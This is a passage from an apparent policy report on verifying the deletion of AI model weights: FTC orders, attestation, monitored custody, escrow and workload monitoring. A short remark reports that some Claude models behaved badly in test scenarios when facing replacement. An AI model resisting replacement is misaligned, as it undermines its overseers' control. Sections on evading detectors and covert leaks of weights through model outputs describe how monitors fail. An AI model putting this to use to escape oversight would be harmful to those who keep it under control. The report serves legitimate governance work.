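Neither kind of destruction removes the knowledge needed to start again. Engineers who have deleted a model still know how they designed and trained it, just as chemists still know how to make sarin. Competitors may also have learned from the model without possessing its weights, through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese firms of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The company says distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six China-based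 firms of similar campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). If these accusations are right, deleting every copy of Claude would not remove the collected answers or any models trained on them.

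## Attestation: sworn statements and signed hardware reports

Inspectors who cannot find a hidden copy can still ask for an attestation, which is an assurance from a person or a chip that there isn't one. A company officer can swear that the company has deleted a model everywhere, including places no inspector has seen, but may be lying or mistaken. A chip can sign a report on the software in its machine. The report is very hard to forge but covers only that machine.

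### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, already orders companies to delete AI models and accepts their sworn statements that they have done so. It uses these orders to stop companies from profiting from data they obtained improperly. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the practice to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had to delete any algorithms derived from data it had harvested from Facebook users.

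In January 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, maker of a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition without proper consent. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had 90 days to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users. That wording probably covers compressed versions of a model as well as the original.

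Everalbum also had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, confirming the deletion. The order lets the company choose who signs. Under federal law, perjury carries up to five years in prison, but only for someone who swears to something they do not believe. An executive who doesn't know about a copy on an engineer's laptop does not commit perjury by swearing that the company has deleted everything, so the statement is direct evidence only of what the signatory believes.

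The company itself faces civil penalties for each violation of the order. Under federal law, each day of a continuing violation is a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of just over $50,000. A company that kept a forbidden model for a year could owe more than $18 million.

The order has no clause that lets the FTC examine Everalbum's machines or watch the deletion, and it does not define "delete or destroy". The FTC can demand records and further sworn reports within ten days, interview staff who agree, and pose as a customer or supplier. It also keeps its ordinary legal powers to compel evidence. Everalbum may keep a model that the law requires it to preserve, for example as evidence in a lawsuit, but it must describe what it has kept and why. Within 30 days after that duty ends, it must swear that it has deleted the model.

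In March 2022 a court approved similar terms for WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight management service for children as young as eight. According to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), they too had 90 days to delete the affected models and provide a sworn statement. The Justice Department announced that the companies would also pay $1.5 million in civil penalties, which were for collecting the data and did not fund any check on the deletion.

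The pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, signed a settlement in December 2023 that deals more fully with copies held by others. A court approved it the following February. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete its images and any models derived from them, and to swear that it had done so. Within 60 days, Rite Aid also had to identify outside recipients of the images or models, tell them to delete the material and demand written confirmation. It then had to forward any replies to the FTC.

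These recipients did not have to swear to anything, and the clause exempts government entities, so a police force that had received a model would not have to be told to delete it. EPIC, a privacy group, notes in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* that the settlement also requires independent assessments, but the deletion clause relies on Rite Aid's own statement. The FTC had reason to be wary of relying on that statement, since it also accused the company of violating a 2010 order.

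Copies held by others were also a problem in the case of Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which sold data on people's movements. The FTC (2025) finalised an order against them that January. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, they had to delete their historic location data and any products developed from it. But the FTC's proposed *Decision and Order* defines these products as models, algorithms and derived data in the companies' "custody or control", which would exclude a model that a customer had built for itself.

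The order also required the companies to mark the data they sold, for example by planting false records, so that they could detect forbidden resale. A developer could similarly make small changes to the weights in each authorised copy of a model to help trace a leak. This would help only if someone found the leaked copy and the marks were still in it.

The FTC has since become less keen on deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to the facial recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement required no deletion. On the day of the announcement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", but said all options remained open (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

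Clarifai deleted the photos and certified this to the FTC on 7 April, although the agency had not accused it of wrongdoing. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports that the company told a congresswoman's office on 16 April, almost 12 years after receiving the photos, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* points out that nobody outside the company knows whether the models survive elsewhere, for example through licensing or in models derived from them.

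### Why sworn statements work better at home than between rivals

A sworn statement is useful evidence if a developer with a hidden copy would be reluctant to make one. Let *h* again be the probability that a hidden copy exists, and let *s* be the probability that a developer with such a copy would swear that it had none. If every honest developer would swear, the probability of a hidden copy after the statement is:

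P(copy | sworn statement) = hs / (hs + 1 − h)

Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is 0.2 and that nine in ten cheats refuse to sign for fear of the law, so that *s* is 0.1. A signed statement then reduces the probability of a hidden copy from 20 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. If every cheat lied, the probability would stay at 20 per cent. Forgotten copies also weaken the statement, because the signatory does not know there is anything to hide. If half of all hidden copies were forgotten, *s* would rise to 0.55 and the probability would fall only to about 12 per cent.

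Within the United States, several things can keep *s* low. A company gains little from a secret facial recognition model that it can't openly sell, and it risks large penalties if caught. Engineers who know about the copy may also report it, perhaps after leaving for a competitor. The Everalbum order makes such reports more likely, because the company must give the order to every manager whose work it affects and collect a signed receipt. The company must also keep personnel records that include the reason for each departure, which investigators can use to find an engineer it dismissed just before swearing that the model was gone.

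Lawsuits are another risk for a company that lies. Customers who sue over their photos can demand internal emails and question employees under oath during discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Courts can also order an examination of a company's computers. A lawsuit about something else might therefore expose a false statement years later.

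Rival states lack most of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | Inside the United States | Between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution of the signatory | Federal prosecutors can bring charges | The signatory's own government may have ordered the lie |
| Penalties for the organisation | The FTC can seek fines in court | Other states can impose sanctions or leave the treaty, but usually want proof first |
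| Reports by employees | Staff can go to a regulator, often with some legal protection | Staff who talk to foreign inspectors may face charges of espionage |
| Compelled evidence | Courts can order a company to produce documents and witnesses | No court can reliably compel a government that refuses |

Employees who disclose violations can face serious risks. Vil Mirzayanov, for example, faced charges for describing the Novichok programme. A treaty could protect people who report violations, but if a government had ordered the violation, the same government would have to enforce that protection.

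Sworn statements could still help when the government is honest and the developer is not. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to apply its prohibitions to people in its territory and back them with criminal penalties. An AI treaty could similarly require each party to punish false statements about deletion. Before assuring other states that a model had been deleted, a government could collect sworn statements from the executives, administrators and cloud providers who had handled it. The statements would make an honest government's declaration more complete and give inspectors the names of people to interview.

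### How a chip reports on its own machine

Remote attestation is a way for someone at a distance to check what software a machine is running. The program usually runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. NVIDIA's AI chips have offered a mode of this kind since the H100. A typical check has five steps:

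1. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software before running it, and adds the hash to a running record in a protected part of the hardware.
2. The verifier sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
3. The chip signs a report containing the running record, the challenge and any result from the program. It uses a private key that is supposed never to leave the chip.
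4. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. A certificate from the chip maker confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The verifier compares the running record with the value it expects from the approved software.

The first step is called measured start-up. If *R* is the running record, *c* is the next piece of software and *H* is a hash function, the machine updates the record as follows:

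R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(c))

Each new value depends on all the earlier ones, so the owner cannot remove an entry without restarting the machine. Changing even one byte of the software produces a completely different record. The owner cannot reuse an old report because it would lack the challenge, a number the verifier has just chosen.

To verify a deletion, both sides would first review a small program and agree on its expected hash. The program would find the weights file, confirm that the file's hash matched the model named in the treaty, overwrite the file and read the space back. Inspectors could then check from the signed report that the approved program had run on a genuine chip after they sent their challenge, and that it had reported erasing the right file. They would not need to see the weights or trust the developer's administrators.

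The report does not guarantee that the drive carried out its instructions. Drives are outside the protected part of the processor, so the spare cells that can defeat a proof of secure erasure are a problem here too. A matching hash shows only that the program is the one both sides approved, and that program may still contain mistakes the reviewers missed.

The report also does not cover what happened to the file before deletion. If the developer copies the model to a portable drive and then runs the deletion program, the signed report will be accurate and equivalent to one from an honest developer. The running record might include a copying tool used since the machine last started, but the developer can clear the record by restarting. Valid reports for every declared copy would therefore support only the correctness of the declaration, not its completeness.

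### Starting attestation when the model is created

Attestation could provide evidence about earlier copies of the weights, but the developer would have to train the model inside trusted execution environments from the first step, using software the verifier had approved. Whenever the weights left protected memory, for example as a checkpoint, the software would encrypt them. It would release the key only to another program that had passed attestation and followed the same rules.

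At the start, only attested programs can read the weights, and each passes readable weights or keys only to other attested programs. Every readable copy should therefore remain inside an attested program, however many times the developer moves or copies the model. If each program also records every release of a key, inspectors have a list to check when the treaty requires deletion. The programs would erase their readable copies and keys and sign reports confirming it. Forgotten encrypted backups would then matter little, because they could not be read without the keys.

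The approved software must never show an encryption key to a person, because anyone who obtained the key could decrypt every backup that used it. A 256-bit key can be written as 64 letters and digits, so someone could carry it out on a scrap of paper. Engineers now routinely open checkpoints on ordinary computers when something goes wrong, and they would lose that freedom.

Every machine that handles readable weights, from the training cluster to the inference servers, would need attestation. If even one were unprotected, its owner could copy the weights without leaving a record. Attestation also wouldn't stop someone from using a model's answers to reproduce it, including by distillation.

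Even a perfect chain covers only one training run. If the developer started from an older model's weights, someone may still have an unrecorded copy of them. The developer could also repeat the training outside the chain, with the same code and data, and get a nearly identical model. That second run would need many chips, so limits on training would be more likely to expose it than to expose a copied file.

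For models that already exist, it is too late to do this, and their earlier history would still depend on logs and sworn statements.

### Trusting the chip maker

The verifier has to trust the chip maker even if it trusts nobody else. A maker that kept copies of its chips' private keys could forge their reports, and it could also issue certificates for keys that did not belong to genuine chips. This risk is modest in ordinary business, because a cloud customer and its provider can usually both rely on NVIDIA, Intel or AMD, but it would be serious under a treaty between the United States and China. All three companies are American, so Chinese inspectors checking an American developer would have to believe that the US government could not pressure the companies into signing false reports. American inspectors would have the same concern about Chinese chips.

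The developer must trust the chip maker too, because a hidden function in the chip could expose the weights or shut the machine down. China's internet regulator raised this kind of concern in July 2025, when it summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors.

The two sides could reduce the need for trust by requiring signatures from two chips, one made in each country. A false report would then require cooperation between both makers or a successful attack on both chips. The second chip would have to observe the machine's behaviour directly, since otherwise it would only be signing the first chip's report. The two sides could also examine randomly chosen chips in a laboratory, although a small malicious change is hard to find among billions of transistors.

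The developer also possesses the chips, which makes a treaty harder to protect than an ordinary cloud service. Researchers have repeatedly published attacks that defeat the protections of commercial trusted hardware. A government that wanted to keep a model could have a well-funded laboratory attack its own machines for years, and would need to succeed only once. Chip makers can often fix a flaw after it is discovered, but the fix cannot retrieve weights that someone has already copied. Inspectors who relied on attestation from the time the model was created would therefore also want to guard the machines and monitor the buildings that hold them.

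## Custody: keeping weights inside monitored facilities

Inspectors could try to stop any copy of the weights from leaving a site they monitor, since they cannot search the whole world for hidden copies. Under this arrangement, called custody, the developer would train the model at a closed site and keep every copy there from the first checkpoint onwards. Inspectors would monitor everything that left. When the treaty required deletion, they would wipe or destroy all the equipment there that could hold the weights.

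Custody is the closest equivalent to a chemical depot under seal. Inspectors can stand at the door and list the equipment that enters the building, so they don't have to rely on a list of the model's copies, which only the developer can make. If no weights have left and inspectors have wiped everything on their own list, no copy survives, even if the developer has lost track of how many it made.

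Cankaya's working paper describes most of the parts such a site would need, although it has the broader aim of checking what work AI machines do under an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China. The parts are at different stages of development, and nobody has tested them together against a determined government.

| Part | Purpose in custody | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments to checkpoints | Identify the files to delete | Demonstrated |
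| Network taps | Record all data leaving by cable | Only designed, though similar devices are on sale |
| Guards and cameras | Stop people from removing drives | Demonstrated at other secure sites |
| Shielded, tamper-evident enclosures | Block hidden radio and other signals | Demonstrated for single rooms, only outlined for data centres |
| Tests of model outputs | Limit leaks hidden in answers | Prototyped |
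| Rules enforced by chips | Prevent unapproved use | Mostly only designed |
| Final memory wipe | Remove every copy inside | Prototyped |

### Fixing the identity of each checkpoint

Under Cankaya's proposal, a developer would commit to every checkpoint during training by computing the file's cryptographic hash and giving the inspectors the hash but not the file. The inspectors cannot reconstruct the weights from the hash, and the developer cannot later produce a different file that matches it. Hashing the one-terabyte example file takes about eight minutes at 2 gigabytes a second.

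At deletion, inspectors can then check that the files they are shown are the ones training produced. The commitments would also cover the data used between checkpoints, so inspectors could pick two neighbouring checkpoints and have an on-site machine repeat part of the training between them. A decoy would pass only if the developer had actually trained it, and inspectors might notice the computing power that training used.

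Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Cankaya has reproduced that order in software for a 4-billion-parameter model generating text, but calls the program a proof of concept.

### Recording what leaves by cable

A site that serves users must send data out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a network tap, a device that intercepts the traffic on each cable between the data centre and the outside world. It would work as follows:

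1. The tap divides the passing data into groups and computes a hash of each.
2. It sends the inspectors only the hashes. The developer stores the data.
3. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the developer must produce the matching data in a sealed auditing room at the site.
4. Computers in the room check the data against the hashes and test whether the declared work explains them, for example by running a user's question through the model again.
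5. The room releases only a short verdict.

The developer cannot rewrite its records afterwards, because altered data would no longer match the hashes. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one of them, however much traffic the site handles.

A stolen model could be a much smaller share of the traffic than that. A 100-gigabit link carries 32,400 terabytes in 30 days at full speed, so the example model would be one part in 32,400. The same 3,200 checks would have a 9 per cent chance of finding any of the model, and inspectors would need about 97,000 for a 95 per cent chance. That may still be practical, since Cankaya expects software to screen millions of tasks a day.

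The developer and the inspectors each have reason to distrust a tap built by the other, because the developer's secrets pass through it and the inspectors depend on its hashes. Cankaya doubts that rival states could agree on any complex chip, and notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The design therefore gives each side its own processors and connects them through glass splitters, which copy the light in a fibre and have no circuits that could hide anything. Each side can see exactly what the other's equipment sends.

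Nobody has built the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, far below the 100 gigabits of a typical outside link. Other researchers have built equipment that does part of the job at that faster speed. Stock exchanges already tap and timestamp their traffic, and Cankaya reports that Deutsche Börse used 60 devices for this in Frankfurt.

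### Guarding the building

The taps are useful only if data cannot leave by another route. Cankaya would have inspectors continuously monitor the perimeter, the cabling, everyone who enters or leaves, and the devices people touch inside. The inspectors would also examine randomly chosen components and could send some to a laboratory.

Drives would need the strictest rule. Munitions at Blue Grass could leave storage only to be destroyed, and a custody site could apply the same rule to anything that stores data. Technicians would often need to replace parts. From Meta's records of training its Llama 3 model, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use, or about 96 a day at a site with 200,000 AI chips. Inspectors would have to watch the old parts being destroyed before the scrap could leave the site.

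Equipment can also send signals by radio, sound or changes in the power supply. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such leaks below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. That is probably enough to protect weights, because the example file would take about 250 years to transmit at one kilobit a second. Governments already build shielded rooms to a stricter standard, but workers assemble and test the best power filters largely by hand, which would be too slow for whole data centres.

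A channel too slow to leak the weights could still leak an encryption key. At one kilobit a second, a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second. Encrypted backups therefore have to stay inside the building too, because a leaked key could be used to decrypt any copy held outside.

### Leaks through the model's answers

Guards and shielding don't stop someone from hiding weights in data that the site is supposed to send out. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. Someone who controls the server could make choices that look random but encode pieces of the weights.

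*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* tests a defence in which each answer has a recorded seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices in advance. A trusted server later repeats the calculation for a sample of answers, using the same seeds, and looks for tokens that differ. It can check a whole answer in one pass, so checking takes less computing than generating the answer. Rounding can change some tokens even when nothing is being leaked, so the test has to tolerate some differences, and a leak can go undetected only if it stays within that tolerance.

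The experiment used 500 prompts and four open models. For the largest, with 30 billion parameters, the test cut the information that could leak undetected to less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum. A one-terabyte model that might otherwise leak in a day would then take more than 200 days to steal. The paper gives the false alarm rate as 1 in 100 in one place and 1 in 10,000 in another. Even the lower rate would mean 100 false alarms for every million tokens.

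The result also depends on how much the site sends out. Cankaya and colleagues convert the 0.5 per cent limit to about 0.1 bits per token and apply it to 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

time = file size in bits ÷ (tokens per second × bits leaked per token)

= 8 × 10¹² ÷ (4 × 10⁸ × 0.1) = 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days

This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the cheat controls every answer. A hacker who has broken into one server is unlikely to have that much control, but under a treaty the suspect is the developer, which runs all the servers. The experiment also assumes a trustworthy checking server, secure logs and no other way for the weights to leave, so inspectors would have to control those parts of the system themselves.

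The table gives the time needed to leak the example model at this rate and at three lower ones.

| Leak rate | 8-bit version (1 terabyte) | 4-bit version (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 megabytes a second (the worst case above) | 2.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 5.8 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |
| 125 bytes (1 kilobit) a second | about 250 years | about 130 years |

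A leak has to finish before inspectors wipe the site, so the longer custody lasts, the slower the leak can be. If the developer must delete the model within 90 days, the 4-bit version has to leak at 64 kilobytes a second or more. Over five years, about 3 kilobytes a second would be enough. *Verifying LLM Inference* suggests that a model may have lost its value by the time a slow leak finishes. This is more reassuring for a company worried about competitors than for the parties to a treaty, since a model that can help design a weapon today could still do so in five years.

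Slow leaks are also hard to detect. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* used the earlier test as a simple alarm and found that it went off on nearly every leak-free stream of 250 answers. The paper's new method first measures how often leak-free answers contain suspicious differences, then accumulates evidence across answers. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, provided that later traffic resembles the traffic used to set it up.

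In simulations, this method caught every attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed sometimes escaped detection. On one model, the method never detected a leak of 0.03 bits per token within 250 answers. At that rate, the example model's weights would leave the 200,000-chip site in about eight days. Inspectors would see far more than 250 answers in that time, however, and might collect enough evidence to detect the leak.

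Such leaks would be much harder to hide if developers made their calculations exactly repeatable, because any difference would then need an explanation. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does this for a large model with supposedly little loss of speed.

A cap on outgoing data would be simpler, but the developer could not then offer the model to many users. At four bytes per token, a cap of 10 kilobytes a second allows 2,500 tokens a second, little more than the assumed output of one chip. A developer that used the model only for its own research might accept such a cap. A developer that had closed its service to await deletion would need to send out almost no data, so a treaty could reasonably require the service to close first.

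### Rules built into chips

Chips could enforce some of these rules through what researchers call hardware-enabled guarantees. For example, a chip might decrypt the weights only at an approved site, or run only models that inspectors have approved. Cankaya and colleagues mention proposals for a component to monitor the data passing through a chip's memory, and for tamper-proof enclosures around individual chips. The signed reports that some chips already produce are a step in this direction, but they only record what software ran.

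A rule built into a chip would still apply if someone moved the chip to a secret site, where inspectors had no taps or guards. But chips already in use lack such rules, and new designs take years to reach data centres. Both sides would also have to trust the manufacturer. Cankaya cites research in which a change to the chemical treatment of the silicon sabotaged a chip. The change didn't alter the chip's layout and was almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore advises researchers to give low priority to complex chips that both sides must trust. That may be right for an agreement needed within months, but it leaves inspectors without a safeguard that still works after a chip is moved.

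### Watching the chips that could run a copy

If a copy leaves the facility anyway, inspectors can watch for its use. A person who smuggles out a drive has to avoid detection once, but anyone who runs the model has to avoid it every day. If inspectors had an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing each day, the chance of running the model unnoticed for a year would be about 2.5 per cent (0.99^365). A government that feared exposure might decide that the copy was not worth using.

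A hidden copy running on a few chips would also give a state little economic or military power. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, an eight-chip server would produce 16,000 tokens a second, or 1/25,000 of the output of a 200,000-chip site. A treaty aimed only at large-scale use could therefore tolerate a few such servers if inspectors could account for nearly all the other chips.

Inspectors could pick a sample of chips from sales and ownership records and check where each one is. As with the rockets at Blue Grass, a sample would reveal large losses far more reliably than small ones. If eight chips out of a million on record were missing, inspectors would have to check about 312,000 for a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one loss.

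Inspectors could learn what the chips are doing by measuring the electricity they draw. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work in five-second samples. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained to recognise.

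Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of them, the software detected at least 99 per cent of samples, even when it had no examples of that disguise to learn from. For the fourth, it detected between 48 and 88 per cent, or at least 98 per cent with an additional rule. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. An earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari relied on readings from the chips' own sensors, which the operator's software could falsify. An external probe avoids that problem, but inspectors need access to the machine to fit it.

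*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that records permitted work and flags anything that looks different, without needing examples of forbidden work. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The experiment used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters. It also showed that if the operator contaminates the original recording, the monitor can miss hidden training and give no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

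A meter on the whole building would be easier to install. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that detects this rhythm. It identified at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. The best disguise concealed up to 73 per cent of five-minute samples, but the meter detected at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, that disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train a model equally well. Kimpson and colleagues have not tested the method on a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

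These experiments are more useful for catching a developer that tries to train a deleted model again than for catching one that runs a hidden copy. Most monitored chips may be running models (inference) legally, so inspectors would have to tell a forbidden model from a permitted one, and average power use is a poor way to do this. *WattGPU* (2026) compared 42 language models and found that chips working through stored requests at full capacity used close to their maximum power whichever model they ran. More detailed readings might distinguish the models, but Kimpson's experiment does not settle this because it used the same model design for all the AI work.

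Regenerating the answers is more promising. According to *Verifying LLM Inference*, a related method can detect within 300 tokens that a server is running a 4-bit version of a model instead of the original. Inspectors could use it to check whether a site's answers came from the models it had declared. But they would need the answers and the seeds, so the method only works at sites with taps or similar records.

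### Why hidden copies may still matter

The main objection is that none of this equipment can monitor a chip that inspectors do not know about. Someone may have bought it before the treaty, smuggled it across a border or made it in an undeclared factory. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing from their design. One hidden server producing 16,000 tokens a second would generate about 1.4 billion tokens a day, or roughly a billion words. That is ample for a small team planning a cyberattack.

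Running a model also takes fewer chips as hardware improves. The one-terabyte file needs eight H200s but only four of NVIDIA's later B300s, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each. Two B300s could hold the 4-bit version. A treaty that monitored only large groups of chips would have to keep lowering its threshold, and inspectors would need access to more and more ordinary businesses. At some point, governments would probably find the expense and the loss of privacy unacceptable.

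Like attestation, custody comes too late for models that already exist. Inspectors could seal the sites that hold such a model today and prevent further copying there, and they could keep a published model off the large sites they control. But they could not stop people from using earlier copies elsewhere.

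## Escrow: giving up the weights or their keys instead of deleting them

A treaty could take a dangerous model out of its developer's control without deleting it. Under this arrangement, called escrow, the developer gives up either the weights or the key that decrypts them. Escrow would suit governments that want a model out of use but are not ready to lose it permanently. It can take three forms.

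| Form | What the developer keeps | What others hold | Who can restore the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| File escrow | Nothing | The weights | The holder alone |
| Key escrow | The encrypted weights | The key | The developer and the key holder together |
| Split-key escrow | The encrypted weights | Shares of the key | The developer and an agreed number of share holders |

File escrow is the simplest, but it requires the most trust, because the developer has to hand over its most valuable trade secret to a holder that could run the model or have it stolen. With key escrow, neither side has a working model on its own. But the key holder could secretly send the developer the key in a fraction of a second, and if the holder lost the key, nobody could recover the model. Splitting the key reduces both risks.

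### Splitting a key among five holders

The usual method comes from *How to Share a Secret*, by the cryptographer Adi Shamir (1979). The paper starts with a puzzle about 11 scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

Shamir replaced the locks with a curve. Two points fix a straight line, but it takes three to fix a parabola. To split a key so that any three of five holders can recover it, a computer does the following:

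1. It treats the key as a number, *D*, and picks a prime number *p* larger than *D*.
2. It picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and forms q(x) = D + ax + bx². It divides each result by *p* and keeps only the remainder.
3. It gives the five holders q(1), q(2), q(3), q(4) and q(5), then erases *D*, *a* and *b*.

Take a toy key of 42, with *p* = 97, *a* = 15 and *b* = 7. The five shares are 64, 3, 53, 20 and 1. The first three holders can recover the key like this:

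D = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3) = 192 − 9 + 53 = 236, which leaves a remainder of 42

Any other three holders can do the same with a slightly different formula. If only the first two holders cooperate, they know that *D* is the remainder when 183 + q(3) is divided by 97, but q(3) could be any number from 0 to 96. Each possibility gives a different key, so all 97 keys remain equally likely, however much computing power the two holders have. A real 256-bit key needs a much larger prime, but the method is the same.

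In general, any *k* of the *n* holders can recover the key, but *k* − 1 of them learn nothing about it. Destroying *n* − *k* + 1 shares leaves only *k* − 1, which makes the key unrecoverable. In the example, that means destroying 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 shares.

This works only if nobody has kept the complete key, a copy of a destroyed share or an unencrypted copy of the model. Shamir similarly counts a departing holder's share as deleted only when it is inaccessible "even to himself". A share is as easy to copy as any other small file, so inspectors who watch a holder destroy one cannot be sure that no other copies remain.

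The choice of holders can remove part of this difficulty. Suppose the United States and China each hold two shares of the key to an American model, a neutral body holds one, and recovering the key takes four shares. Neither country can recover the key without the other, even with the neutral body's help. But either can make recovery impossible by destroying its own two shares, since only three would then remain. China would not need to inspect anyone else's share to know that the key could not be rebuilt, but it would still have to trust that nobody had kept the whole key when the computer split it.

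With a threshold of three, the same distribution would be a mistake, because either country could recover the key with the neutral body's help.

Some important systems already use split keys. According to the textbook chapter *Secret Sharing*, seven people hold shares of a key that helps authenticate the internet's address system, and any five of them can recover it after a disaster. That arrangement protects against losing a key that everyone wants to keep, but under a treaty some of the holders might want the key to be lost.

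### Erasing a model by destroying its key

Cryptographic erasure means destroying every copy of an encryption key so that the data encrypted with it can't be read. It is fast, since the key may be only 32 bytes long, and it also works on forgotten backups and stolen copies of the encrypted data.

Inspectors would then have to show that no copy of the key survives, rather than no copy of the weights. The key is about 31 billion times smaller than the one-terabyte example file, so it is even easier to hide. Encrypting the key with a second key would, in Shamir's words, "change the problem rather than solve it", because someone would then have to protect the second key.

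Destroying the key also leaves intact any readable copies made before encryption. Only confining the weights from the moment the model is created could rule out such copies. Encryption adds another risk, because the machine that performs it holds both the key and the readable weights. Inspectors would want to supervise that machine and wipe it afterwards.

The encrypted file is also only as secure as its cipher. Shamir's shares would resist a computer of unlimited power, but someone might break the file's encryption during decades of storage. The holders could avoid this risk by splitting the weights themselves instead of a key. Each share would be about as large as the original file, so five shares of the example model would take up about five terabytes, which is cheap to store. For permanent elimination, it would be safer to also destroy every encrypted file that inspectors can find.

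### Reasons to keep the model

Investigators might need the weights as evidence. If a model had helped someone carry out an attack, they would want to test what it could do and find out whether its developer had known. The FTC's order against Everalbum exempted from deletion any models that the law required the company to preserve. Investigators could answer some of their questions from a hash, test results and training records, but they could not run new tests on a deleted model.

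Safety researchers can also use old models, either to compare them with their successors or to look for dangerous behaviour that nobody knew to test for when the models were new. And if a government discovered that it had banned a model by mistake, it could reverse escrow within days, far faster than a developer could retrain a deleted model.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* pledged to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's reasons included research and the interests of users attached to its models. It also noted that some Claude models had behaved badly in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement, and thought that gentler retirement might reduce this. Finally, it considered it possible, though speculative, that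 models have interests of their own that matter morally. thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the pledge as going beyond anything the blogger had seen from other AI laboratories.

Anthropic has since changed the terms of its pledge. In the document that describes the character it wants Claude to have, it makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights, so a treaty written into national law would override the pledge. The company also promises to look for a way to preserve the weights if it ceases to exist. If that happened before the treaty became law, Anthropic would probably give the weights to someone else, and inspectors would have another holder to trace.

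A model can also keep running after it is retired. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, without promising to do the same for later models. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed six other models as retired and repeated the commitment to preserve weights. It also noted that Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's version of the Claude service set their own retirement dates. A model that its developer no longer offers may therefore still be running on another company's machines.

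Escrow could also make developers less tempted to cheat. A developer that expects to lose a valuable model forever has a strong reason to hide a copy, and the hope of getting the model back would weaken that reason. Suppose that offering escrow instead of deletion cut the initial probability of a hidden copy from 20 to 10 per cent. By the formula for failed searches, a search that had a 56 per cent chance of finding a copy if one existed, but found nothing, would lower the probability by the same amount. Nobody has measured the effect of offering escrow, and it would probably be small for a developer that wanted to use the model immediately.

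### Reasons to destroy it

The main argument against escrow is that the prohibited model still exists. If the treaty collapsed, the holders could restore the model as soon as enough of them combined their shares. A state that had deleted its model would have to train another, and inspectors or foreign intelligence services might notice the thousands of chips at work. Under escrow, each government would have to consider how quickly its rivals could recover their models, and might prepare to recover its own first.

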